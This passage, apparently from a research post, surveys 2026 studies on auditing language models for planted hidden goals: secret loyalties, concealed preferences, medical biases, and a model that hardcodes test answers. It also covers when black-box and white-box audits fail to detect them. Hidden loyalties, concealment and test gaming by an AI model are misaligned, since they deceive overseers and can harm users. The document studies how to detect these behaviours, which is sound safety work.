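|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the openings of the target's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
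| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation were often easy to find. Using only chat, the agent reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, and it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. This fits the sampling argument, which implies that goals with large everyday effects should be easy to find.

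When the agent only chatted with the target model, it rarely noticed that the target gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When it used a tool that has the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

At other times the agent had a clue but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that verifying a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one from a large space is hard.

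White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four points. In the hardest group, which was trained on sample conversations and had that stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

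These results don't fit well with the view of Banerjee and Aarne, who consider black-box tests inadequate and recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. But at least one of the white-box tools was poor. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way of steering models towards honesty, which raised the discovery rate on the document-trained models from 35–39% to 83–91%. The best black-box tool in AuditBench had reached 83–87% on the same groups of models, so the two kinds of access may be about equally useful for these models.

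### Easy to measure and hard to think of

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a preference for Fanta. The model named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about favourite soft drinks but almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

The auditors knew that the model might have a hidden preference, but not what kind. Petri identified a preference for a soft drink in 33% of 30 sessions, each with up to 30 turns, and the AuditBench agent did so in 17%. For a model that preferred owls, the rates were 37% and 13%. The rates are low because it is hard to think of asking about soft drinks or animals, though either preference is obvious to anyone who asks.

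The auditors also reported preferences that nobody had planted, most often a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which came up in about a quarter of sessions. At that rate, 30 sessions would almost certainly produce at least one such report, so a single report is weak evidence that a preference is real. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how often separate sessions reach the same conclusion. Even this count would barely have distinguished the real preference for Fanta, reported in 33% of sessions, from the imaginary one for nuclear energy.

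They amplify the preference before the audit. They attach a small block of trainable values to the original model, where it works like an invisible prompt, and train the block so that the model imitates the suspect model's word probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The block is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it keeps the strongest consistent one, the preference, and loses many of the smaller changes that had concealed it. Petri then found the preference for Fanta in every session and the preference for owls in 70%, while the AuditBench agent found them in 67% and 30%.

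This method needs the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities, but no guess about the bias's topic. Talaei and colleagues planted their biases by training the model to imitate its own behavior under a hidden prompt, so the method may work less well on biases planted in other ways. They also warn that some biases may be too weak to amplify.

### Auditing a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger trained three Qwen models to serve a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved normally. In new conversations that met the condition, the models encouraged action about 70% of the time, so three such conversations would reveal the behaviour at least once 97% of the time.

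Auditors who didn't have these conversations did far worse. Lamerton and Roger tried five standard black-box techniques, including asking the model about its loyalties and writing the start of its reply. None worked unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and knowing the activating condition wasn't enough. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique worked 17% of the time. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so a technique that never worked in these tests could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%.

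Petri did little better until it had both the name and the condition. The behaviour then appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the three models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of audits even before its loyalty training, so auditors still needed a model without that training for comparison.

Few ordinary users would meet the activating condition, so random sampling would rarely reveal this loyalty. But the training also changed the model's everyday answers. For the middle-sized model, the relative entropy between the versions before and after training was about 0.0043 nats per token on ordinary chats. At that rate, a tester who can compute both versions' probabilities needs about 1,300 tokens to tell them apart with 5% error rates. A harmless update would also change the answers, though, and the change measured here doesn't reveal the politician's name.

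Lamerton and Roger ran no white-box tests, but they did ask a language model to rate 100 random training conversations for anything concerning. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. B could try the same with the successor's training data if A handed over all of it.

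### Biases that ordinary patients set off

The biases in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) are closer to a constant tilt in the model's answers. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of a Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent saw ten answers to questions where the bias applied, then had 15 turns to question the model or use white-box tools.

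Across 163 models, the agent identified the race bias most successfully and the age bias least. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to identify. Without white-box tools, the agent did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A tester who already suspected age wouldn't need the model to mention it. They could compare answers to questions with and without the relevant feature of the patient, as Wang and colleagues did to measure the bias.

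They also found that damage from the training can affect an audit. A tool that reads internal activity detected more of the bias in race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of it in gender-biased models that kept more of their general conversational ability. Success rates on specially trained models may therefore overstate or understate how well an audit would work on a model like the successor.

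### Guessing the behaviour without guessing the condition

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a hidden behaviour without having to guess the context that triggers it. They train a suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already shows the behaviour in some context learns to show it everywhere more readily than a model that doesn't. If too many weights can change, both models learn it easily and the difference disappears.

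The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but not the same as it. For a model sceptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The tester doesn't need to know when the behaviour appears, but has to guess roughly what it is and do at least one training run for each guess. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

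B could train one copy of the successor to favour A blatantly and another to favour B. If the first copy learned much faster, B would have reason to be suspicious, even without an honest successor for comparison. But Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that are obvious once they appear, and the method might not detect a tilt of 0.01.

### Weaker goals and honest models

Most of these planted goals had large effects on the relevant inputs. Researchers sometimes took care to hide them on other inputs, as with Fanta, but seldom tried to make them as weak as possible. An auditor who asks 30 questions can reliably detect only shifts of about 30 percentage points or more from an even split, even if it knows exactly what to count. The audits are therefore little evidence of how well such agents would find a tilt of 0.01, which takes tens of thousands of rulings to detect.

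The auditors also knew, or had good reason to think, that the models had hidden behaviours. All 56 models in the main AuditBench collection had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and that auditors find it 58% of the time but also report a hidden goal in 25% of the models without one. Only about 2% of their reports would then be correct.

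B could reduce this problem by using auditing agents only to suggest candidates. If the agents read a first set of rulings and propose 1,000 scores whose honest averages B knows, B can check all the scores on the same 212,000 fresh cases. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, and B has at least a 95% chance of catching a goal that moves any of those scores by 0.01.
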